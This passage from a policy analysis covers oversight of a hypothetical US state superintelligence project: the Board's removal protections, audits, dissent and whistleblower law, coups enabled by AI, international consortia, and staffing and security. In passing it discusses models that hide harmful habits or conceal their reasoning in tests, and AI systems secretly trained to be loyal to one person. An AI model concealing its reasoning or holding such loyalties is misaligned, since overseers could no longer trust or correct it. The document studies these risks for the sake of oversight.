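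The Board's lawyers could also argue that the FTC acts against private companies, whereas the Board would only restrain the government's own project. But this difference could equally hurt their case. The Court wanted to protect the President's control of the executive branch, and a Board that blocked a federal defence programme would interfere with that control more directly than the FTC does when it sues a company. The Court has not decided this question, but Congress would be wise to design the Board assuming that the President can dismiss any member at any time.

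#### What Congress could still do

The Congressional Research Service identifies several tools that the ruling appears to leave intact. Congress can require Senate consent for appointments, a quorum for decisions and a supermajority for action. How well these requirements would protect an AI Board depends on what happens when its seats are empty.

If the project may proceed unless the Board objects, a President can remove the obstacle by dismissing the members and leaving their seats empty. If the project needs the Board's approval, no new run can start while the Board is empty. The President then has a reason to fill the seats, and the Senate has some influence over who fills them.

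The law would also have to require a fixed number of votes for approval. Suppose approval takes a four-fifths majority, and a five-member Board votes three to two for a dangerous run. The President then dismisses the two who objected. If the majority is calculated only from members in office, the remaining three can approve the run unanimously. If the law requires four votes regardless of vacancies, they are still one short, and the President has to find a replacement whom the Senate will confirm.

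If no party could hold more than three seats, the fourth vote would have to come from outside the President's party. The limit would help only if that member were independent in practice, since the President could nominate a loyal supporter who belonged to no party, and a cooperative Senate could confirm that nominee within days.

A determined President might instead tell the contractors to train the model without approval. Congress could forbid spending public money on an unapproved run, which would give staff a clear legal reason to refuse. These rules would make overriding the Board slower and more visible. They could also leave the project unable to act if the Senate refused to confirm anyone, a drawback that the Congressional Research Service acknowledges for commissions in general.

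### Inspectors general and internal auditors

The Board would decide whether to allow the most important steps, but somebody else would have to check whether staff followed its decisions each day. Hastings-Woodhouse gives this job to an internal audit team, which would also look for weaknesses in the project's safety methods. The separate risk monitoring team would estimate the danger.

Most large federal agencies have an inspector general. Under a 1978 law, these officials can read agency records, subpoena information and receive whistleblower complaints. If the project were a defence contract, the Defense Department's inspector general could investigate it. That office reports to Congress twice a year, and its reports become public within 60 days, except for material whose release would endanger national security.

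Congress has created special inspectors general like the one Hastings-Woodhouse suggests, for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and for the bank rescue programme after the 2008 financial crisis. Those inspectors mainly investigated how money was spent, whereas an AI inspector would have to find out whether a safety method worked or only appeared to.

For that task, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which runs experiments to try to show how the company's own methods could fail. Auditors could, for example, train small models to hide a harmful habit and test whether the project's safety team finds it. If the team found it in only six of ten models, the Board would know not to rely heavily on a clean result from the same tests.

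Inspectors general are no safer from dismissal than commissioners. President Trump removed about 17 of them in January 2025. The law also lets the Secretary of Defense block an inspector general's investigation to protect certain national security secrets, although Congress must be told. Congress could give the AI inspector a direct right to brief selected members of both parties, so that those members would keep their access to the findings if the inspector were dismissed.

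### Dissent inside the project

Some concerns are not urgent or certain enough for the emergency channel, such as a researcher's belief that the whole test programme is measuring the wrong thing. Several agencies have dissent channels for these. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that only report an objection to leaders from those that must resolve it, and wants the project to have the second kind.

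Her main model is the NRC's Differing Professional Opinions process. An employee submits a technical objection, and a three-person panel reviews it. Ideally, the panelists know the subject and work outside the employee's chain of command. An employee who is dissatisfied with the result can appeal. In an AI project, members of the audit team could sit on the panel, and contractors would need the same right to use the process as government staff.

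Hastings-Woodhouse would let a surrogate present the dissenter's case so that the dissenter could stay anonymous. Retaliation has occurred at agencies that formally prohibit it, and fear of it deters people from using existing channels. But a surrogate would offer limited protection in a small secret team. If only four people knew about an experiment, their manager could probably guess which of them had complained.

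The panel would also need a deadline and some power over the disputed work. Otherwise the project could finish a training run before the panel decided whether the run should have started. One option would be to send any unresolved objection to the Board with the next safety case, so that members would have to read it before approving the next step.

#### The gap in whistleblower law

Staff may still need to report concerns outside the project's own procedures. A law for the 2013 fiscal year extended whistleblower protection to many government contractors, and Congress made the extension permanent in 2016. The protection covers people who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

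That wording suits a leaking chemical tank better than an AI model. Suppose a researcher finds that a model conceals its reasoning in 3 out of 1,000 tests. The result might be an early sign that people could lose control of the model, or a harmless quirk of the tests. The researcher cannot say what harm would follow, when, or how likely it is. A court could reasonably decide that the danger was not specific, even if ignoring it would be reckless.

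Hastings-Woodhouse discusses a proposal that would instead protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. This standard would cover the researcher in the example. It would also protect more people who turn out to be wrong. An AI project should probably accept that as long as these people report to someone with the right clearance.

A second gap is that the law may not protect people who use dissent channels. The Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, calls the question "untested." The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, recommends that Congress name dissent channels in the law. For the AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse would add the same wording to the law on contractors.

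*Trump v. Slaughter* could weaken protection for government staff. Law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that the Court cited no exception for the civil service rules that shield many federal workers from political retaliation, though other precedents still protect them. Contractors might be in a stronger position, because their protection restricts their employers, not the President. But the government can withdraw a contractor's security clearance, and courts rarely second-guess that decision. Anyone without clearance would have to leave the project.

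### Power in the hands of a few

A Board that judged only technical safety could approve a model that did exactly what its operators wanted, even if they wanted to stay in power illegally. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises the danger of concentrated power but leaves it outside the scope of her report.

Harris and Harris address this question more directly. They want controls "analogous to the nuclear chain of command" so that no person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. They also want a way to share its economic benefits with ordinary Americans.

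The nuclear comparison has an important weakness because, in the United States, the President alone can order a nuclear attack. Rules that require two people to act together apply further down the chain, where they stop an officer from launching a weapon without a valid order. Copying this system would protect an AI project from a rogue operator but would not restrain the President.

Harris and Harris leave open how many people should have to approve a major decision, and which decisions count as major. More signatures make abuse harder but also block more legitimate orders. Suppose that each signatory would approve an improper order 30 per cent of the time, and would be absent or wrongly refuse a proper order 5 per cent of the time. If all of them must agree, the results are:

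| Signatures required | Improper orders that succeed | Proper orders that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 3 | 2.7 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 5 | 0.24 per cent | 23 per cent |

The calculation assumes that the signatories decide independently. If the President chose all five for their loyalty, five signatures might be little better than one. It would make more sense to divide the signatures among people who owe their positions to different institutions, such as the two parties in Congress.

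Major decisions are no easier to define. A cyberattack on another country would obviously qualify, but a change to the training that determines whose orders a model obeys could look like routine engineering and have much larger consequences.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. People who seize power normally need soldiers and officials to cooperate, but some may refuse. AI systems could do the same work without refusing. Leaders might openly make these systems loyal to them, or someone might secretly train the systems to serve one person. A small group could also gain a decisive advantage by keeping the most capable systems to itself.

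This argument undermines part of Aschenbrenner's case for state control, which relies on courts and on officers who refuse illegal orders. Those officers would matter much less if AI systems did their jobs. No one has yet carried out a coup this way, so the argument depends on a forecast of what AI will be able to do. The forecast requires only systems that could reliably replace enough soldiers, police and administrators, not superintelligence.

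Davidson and his co-authors recommend training models to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, checking them for secret loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several institutions. The project's auditors could check for secret loyalties. Sharing access would be more controversial, but without comparable AI of their own, Congress and the courts might be unable to tell what the President's systems were doing.

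### Sharing control with other countries

Some authors would limit one leader's power by giving other governments a share in the project. A President could dismiss an American Board member but not a delegate from Japan or the Netherlands.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, proposes Intelsat as a model for an international AI project. Intelsat was an international organisation, founded in 1964, that built and owned a global system of communications satellites. Members' votes depended on how much they invested. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes, but major decisions also needed the support of partners with another 12.5 per cent. Under the same rule, the United States could block any major decision in an AI project but could not approve one alone.

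Intelsat shows that countries can share a valuable technology while one of them keeps the largest vote. But no member could have used a communications satellite to overpower the others. If the AI project's data centre were in the United States, an American government that lost a vote could send troops to seize it. Splitting the key that unlocks the model's weights among the members would protect a stored copy. But a copy in use would have to be unlocked, so whoever controlled the building might still be able to take it.

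*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, goes much further, proposing a single institution as the only one in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would support it collectively, share the benefits, and ban such work everywhere else. If every member had an equal vote, small countries could outvote those that supplied most of the money and chips, but weighting votes by contribution would return control to the great powers.

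Unlike the other plans, MAGIC would end the race between countries. However, the proposal sets aside whether a worldwide ban is politically feasible, and a ban would need verification methods that are not ready. A single global developer would also have no equal that could expose its mistakes. If a small group took control of it, there would be no comparable AI elsewhere to resist them.

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (2025) proposes an arrangement closer to existing alliances. The United States and its allies would build frontier models with private companies. An international agency would monitor national rules, and an agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would discourage an AI race. Because the United States would lead the partnership, it would probably have the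 most influence. Its allies would still have some bargaining power, because Dutch and Japanese companies make equipment that chip factories need.

China would probably see this partnership as a rival bloc. Belfield's treaty is meant to reduce that problem, but under it, countries outside the partnership would give up the most powerful AI while members built it. Many countries without nuclear weapons already complain that the Non-Proliferation Treaty treats them unfairly. They might demand a share of the technology or a vote on its use before accepting a similar bargain.

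A President could also try to withdraw the United States from any of these arrangements. The founding agreement would therefore have to specify what happens to the weights and chips when a member leaves. Other members would find those terms hard to enforce if the data centre were in the United States.

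## Staff, money, law and time the regime would need

Overseeing a state project would take several hundred specialists, most of them with security clearances, and a data centre better protected than any AI company uses today. The US government has neither. Its main office for testing frontier models is small and has spent much of 2026 without a permanent director.

### The offices that exist

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examines models that companies agree to share. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart, AISI, receives. IFP, a US think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, though the two figures may cover different things. If, for illustration, each specialist cost $400,000 a year including overheads, $15 million would pay for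 37 people and leave almost nothing for computers.

AISI's budget is about $80 million, and in 2025 the institute said it had more than 100 technical staff. Neither AISI nor CAISI can compel a developer to hand over a model or stop a release.

CAISI has also been unstable. It lost one director within days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of CAISI's parent institute took over as acting director. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its test results. By November, CAISI had stopped publishing them and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

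CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials from the US AI testing centre would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some people hope the move will bring the centre more money and attention, while critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress its findings. That concern would be more serious if the government were also developing the AI being tested.

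Nuclear regulators are much larger. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that the NRC has nearly 3,000 staff for 54 plants, or about 56 people per plant. After the departures of 2025, there were probably closer to 43 per plant. Many NRC staff work on other things, such as nuclear waste and medical materials. The law requires the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can only advise, to have between 110 and 130 full-time staff.

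These ratios are a weak guide to AI. An AI project would have only one or two sites, but it might build a new model every few months and have to test each one from the beginning, whereas a reactor stays much the same for decades.

### How a shortage of testers weakens a rule

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI eventually test the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

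Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology analysis of the proposal, concludes that the rule would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to test their models. Suppose CAISI has two teams, each test takes six weeks, and the deadline is eight weeks. If three developers submit models on the same day, the third test would start after six weeks and finish after twelve, but the developer could release the model after eight. With a third team, CAISI would finish all three tests on time.

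OpenAI withholds a veto because it doesn't want a single institution to act as gatekeeper. Khan accepts this as a legitimate aim and thinks public disclosure and legal liability could work well enough for most risks. But neither can undo a catastrophe. She suggests a missed deadline should lead to a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. She also notes Anthropic published a competing framework eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

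No run could start without the approval of Hastings-Woodhouse's Board, so a shortage of testers would delay the project. That would give the project's leaders a good reason to pay for more testers, but it would also tempt them to press the existing ones to finish early. The law should therefore probably set a minimum time for each test.

Khan also questions OpenAI's plan to build up a market of private assessors. With only about five frontier developers, she argues, the government could do the assessments itself, more quickly and with better access to classified information. It would still be independent of the companies. The government would lose that independence if it were the developer, so a state project would need some outside assessors however few models it built.

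### A staffing estimate for one project

The table gives an illustrative estimate for one project. It leaves out guards, researchers and the engineers who run the data centre. The first four rows and the stop contacts follow from stated assumptions, some taken from earlier examples. The other numbers are rough guesses.

| Work | Low case | High case | Assumption | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
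| Board and its staff | 15 | 40 | Five members with 10 or 35 staff | Legal power to refuse a run |
| Testing models | 30 | 100 | Five kinds of danger, with 6 or 20 testers for each | Reserved chips and models without safeguards |
| Reviewing alerts | 9 | 105 | 300 alerts a day, at ten minutes or two hours each | Clearance for every subject |
| Reviewing AI-led research | 100 | 750 | Research at 4 or 30 times the normal pace | An enforceable limit on AI agents |
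| Internal audit | 15 | 50 | Rough guess | Access to all records and staff |
| Risk monitoring | 10 | 30 | Rough guess | Unedited test results |
| Stop contacts | 10 | 20 | Two people always on duty, at one or two sites | Shutdown equipment that staff test regularly |
| Tracking rivals and planning for crises | 20 | 60 | Rough guess | Intelligence reports |
| Verification research | 20 | 100 | Rough guess | A national laboratory |
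| Security testing and vetting | 30 | 150 | Rough guess | People who have attacked similar sites |
| **Total** | **259** | **1,405** | | |

The staffing total depends most on the speed of AI-led research. Raising only that assumption, from 4 to 30 times the normal pace, would increase the low case from 259 people to 909. No other single change would add more than 120 people. Checking only one result in ten would cut the high case to 730.

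Even in the low case, the number of overseers is comparable to the few hundred researchers Aschenbrenner expects in the core team. A project could therefore employ as many overseers as builders, or several times as many if AI systems did most of the research.

#### What it would cost

At $400,000 a person, the low case would cost about $104 million a year and the high case about $562 million. The low figure is about 5 per cent of the price of the $2 billion data centre that Gladstone's team inspected.

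That budget is also close to what some legislators want for CAISI. Representative Jay Obernolte believes the centre needs nearly $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. FedScoop reported separately that he offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. CAISI would have to divide the money between several companies' models and its work on standards, so the same budget would buy less oversight of any one developer.

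Khan thinks experts' pay and classified computing facilities would strain a $100 million budget more than ordinary computing would, because running a model for a test costs much less than training it. Large investigations are an exception. A team that used AI services all year at the rate of METR's investigators at OpenAI would spend about $24 million, more than CAISI's whole budget.

A state project would already own the chips, but its testers would have to compete with its researchers for them. Congress could reserve a fixed share for testers and auditors. If the project had 100,000 chips, a 2 per cent share would give them 2,000 that nobody could take for a training run.

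### Why the people are hard to find

Hastings-Woodhouse notes that few people have experience in both AI and auditing, since AI risk assessment is a recent field without settled standards. She would recruit auditors from much the same places as Board members, and from risk managers in other dangerous industries. But the project may already have drafted many or even most of the AI companies' employees to build the model, leaving fewer good researchers who could check it from outside.

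Khan similarly concludes that staff will inevitably move between CAISI and the companies that build frontier models, because the knowledge needed to test those models barely exists anywhere else. She wants rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period between jobs, neither of which OpenAI specifies. A long waiting period could rule out most qualified candidates. It might work better to let former developers join at once but bar them from judging any model they helped build.

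OpenAI suggests giving CAISI the special hiring powers the government used for its semiconductor programme, and letting outside experts serve for short periods. Khan points out that such powers speed up hiring but don't close the gap with industry pay. A tester on a short appointment who plans to return to a contractor may hesitate to stop that contractor's work.

CAISI already has some flexibility in staffing. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest researcher arrangements alongside ordinary federal jobs. A Senate bill would extend until 2035 NIST's power to hire critical technical experts and set security rules for temporary fellows from outside government, according to Congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

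#### Clearances

National security professionals told Harris and Harris that the process for Top Secret clearance is too slow and overlooks useful evidence, including public information. An expert on background checks added that investigators may never learn of a criminal record if the person has since moved to another part of the country.

If recruitment took four months and clearance another eight, a tester would start work a year after the project advertised the job. If the length of task that models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in that year. If 30 per cent of candidates failed or gave up, the project would need 370 candidates to fill the 259 posts in the low case.

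Nationality makes choosing staff harder. A senior researcher at a leading US laboratory told Harris and Harris that well over half of its researchers were born abroad, and that many were Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris report that Chinese intelligence pressures people through relatives or property in China, and they want staff to be intensively vetted and continuously monitored. They acknowledge that foreign researchers have been invaluable to American AI. Excluding all of them would protect some secrets, but the project would lose much of the available talent and still be exposed to spies born in the United States.

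An alternative proposal is to expand the Limited Access Authorization programme, which helps national laboratories employ foreign citizens. The programme could suit the verification team, which needs access to fewer secrets.

Testers with security clearances would still need other agencies to share classified data with them. Khan says the arrangements for sharing that data with CAISI do not yet exist in usable form. A tester cleared to read about biological weapons might still wait months for the agency that holds the files to release them.

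### The site and the weights

Much of the guidance on protecting weights follows a 2024 RAND Corporation report that defines a series of security levels. Level 4 should withstand most standard operations by the most capable state hackers. Level 5 should withstand their top-priority operations, which a superintelligence project would have to expect.

Harris and Harris list some of the measures for Level 5:

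- an isolated network for storing the weights
- regular, rigorous inspections of equipment
- hardware that disables most communication
- protection against side-channel attacks, which extract information from signals such as sound, radio emissions or power use
- mathematical checks that key hardware works as designed

Researchers watched hackers reconstruct the design of a small AI model from the power consumption of the machine running it. Stealing a large model's weights through this kind of side-channel attack would be much harder. The researchers think some states may be able to do so under certain conditions, though they could publish only limited evidence.

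A security expert estimated that reaching Level 4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a massive investment. A company that began when this estimate was published in April 2025 would reach Level 4 between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest. Level 5 would almost certainly require a new building, because features such as shielding and air-duct spacing have to be in the original design.

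The standard covers the theft of weights but not sabotage, and it omits some problems that arise when a project trains one model at several sites. OpenAI's proposed federal framework is even less precise. It calls for companies to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders but doesn't name a security level.

#### Parts and lead times

A new building would still contain foreign parts. Harris and Harris report that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage. A Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 per cent of the small controllers that monitor temperature and power inside servers. These controllers keep running when the server is off and have privileged access to its hardware, so an attacker who controlled one could do a lot of damage.

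The table gives the authors' lead times as of early 2025. Some may have changed since, but the table shows which jobs a project would need to start first.

| Item | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Data centre | Well over a year |
| New gas power plant of several hundred megawatts | Five to seven years, or just over two without delays from permits and supplies |
| US production of critical components | Years |
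| New plant in Arizona for assembling advanced chips | Completion in 2028, with about 10 per cent of the capacity that the chipmaker TSMC plans for that year |

To save time, the authors propose exempting a chosen site from environmental rules and speeding up court cases about it. A White House official warned them that such exemptions can be legally difficult. Even if the exemptions survived in court, the project would have to wait for equipment, since gas turbines had already sold out when the authors wrote.

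A government could begin some cheaper security work now, before deciding whether to start a project. Simple additions to the building could block the least expensive form of an attack that would disable a $2 billion data centre. Engineers could also build a secure cluster of eight chips, let experienced attackers try to break into it, and fix the faults before building a larger one.

### Which powers need Congress

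A President could start a project without a new law but could not give it all the controls that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes.

| Need | What the government can do now | What Congress would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Sign contracts, and perhaps use the Defense Production Act to claim chips | Money, and clearer authority over private data centres |
| A Board | Appoint advisers by executive order | A binding veto that a later President cannot withdraw alone |
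| Tests | Test models that developers agree to share | A duty to hand over models and results |
| Audit | Use existing inspectors general, who can demand records | A specialised inspector with technical staff |
| Dissent | Protect contractors who report a specific danger | Protection for uncertain warnings, and a right for staff to halt a run |
| Clearances | Create a faster process, probably by executive order | Money for investigators |

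The powers in the middle column would mostly help a President build the model, while those in the last column would mostly restrain the project, so a government in a hurry could begin with only the powers that help it build. A June 2026 executive order relies on voluntary tests before release, so it would not supply the missing restraints.

#### Bills and a Pentagon committee

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee approved Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law. The Senate bill on expert hiring would also establish the centre in law, but most of the centre's activities would be voluntary. Permanent status would make the centre harder to abolish and might attract better staff, but it would not by itself let the centre refuse a training run.

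The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers could not deploy such a model without taking part in the testing, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to give Congress options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

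The bill would give a government project only part of what it needs. Its ban applies to deployment, so a project could train a model and use it internally without triggering the ban. Harris and Harris would also choose the Energy Department to oversee a national project. If Congress accepted both ideas, the department would test its own models, a conflict of interest much like the one that led Congress to split up the Atomic Energy Commission.

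The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year already requires the Defense Department to establish a body to plan for general AI, the AI Futures Steering Committee, by 1 April 2026. The committee is supposed to study how general AI might develop, what rivals are doing, and how the department should adopt and govern such systems. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, about two weeks before the Super Intelligence Force's term is due to end.

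The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, so its advice will come from the department that may most want to use the technology. The committee has no power to stop a project, but it could still do useful preparation, such as estimating how many testers with security clearances the department has.

### What to build first

In her analysis of OpenAI's framework, Khan warns against enacting the parts of a regime that are quick to set up before the slower parts exist. Her example is a federal law that cancels state AI rules years before CAISI can replace them. A government project could make the same mistake by absorbing the companies' staff and chips within months. The companies' safety teams and their agreements with outside testers might then disappear long before the Board was ready.

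A safer order would be:

1. **Before the government takes over any company's work:** Congress creates and funds the Board, with its veto and its right to information. The first testers and auditors receive clearances, and security specialists join the design of the site.
2. **Before the first large training run:** The secure site is working. The Board has approved halt thresholds and the tests for them. Staff have practised stopping a run, the auditors have logs that the project can't edit, the risk monitoring team has made its first estimates, and officials have a plan for stolen weights.
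3. **Before internal deployment:** Enough people are on duty to review alerts at all hours. The emergency channel has passed its drills, and limits apply to operators as well as the model.
4. **Before models do AI research:** The project has enough reviewers for the permitted pace and can count the agents, the computing power they use and the changes they make.
5. **Later:** Special chips for verifying treaties and more complete methods for writing safety cases can follow, as long as the project doesn't take a step that depends on them.

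Work on the later items still has to begin early, because they may take the longest. Definitions can also take years. Khan notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and that four years later the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report. A project would need similar definitions for its thresholds before the first run, so experts should start writing them while Congress is debating the law.

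If a project began before its secure site was ready, it would probably have to use an existing data centre, which could not reach Level 5. The Board could then limit the project to security prototypes, better tests and models no more capable than those already available to the public. The theft of such a model would do much less harm, and the project could use the model to train its first overseers while the builders finished the site.
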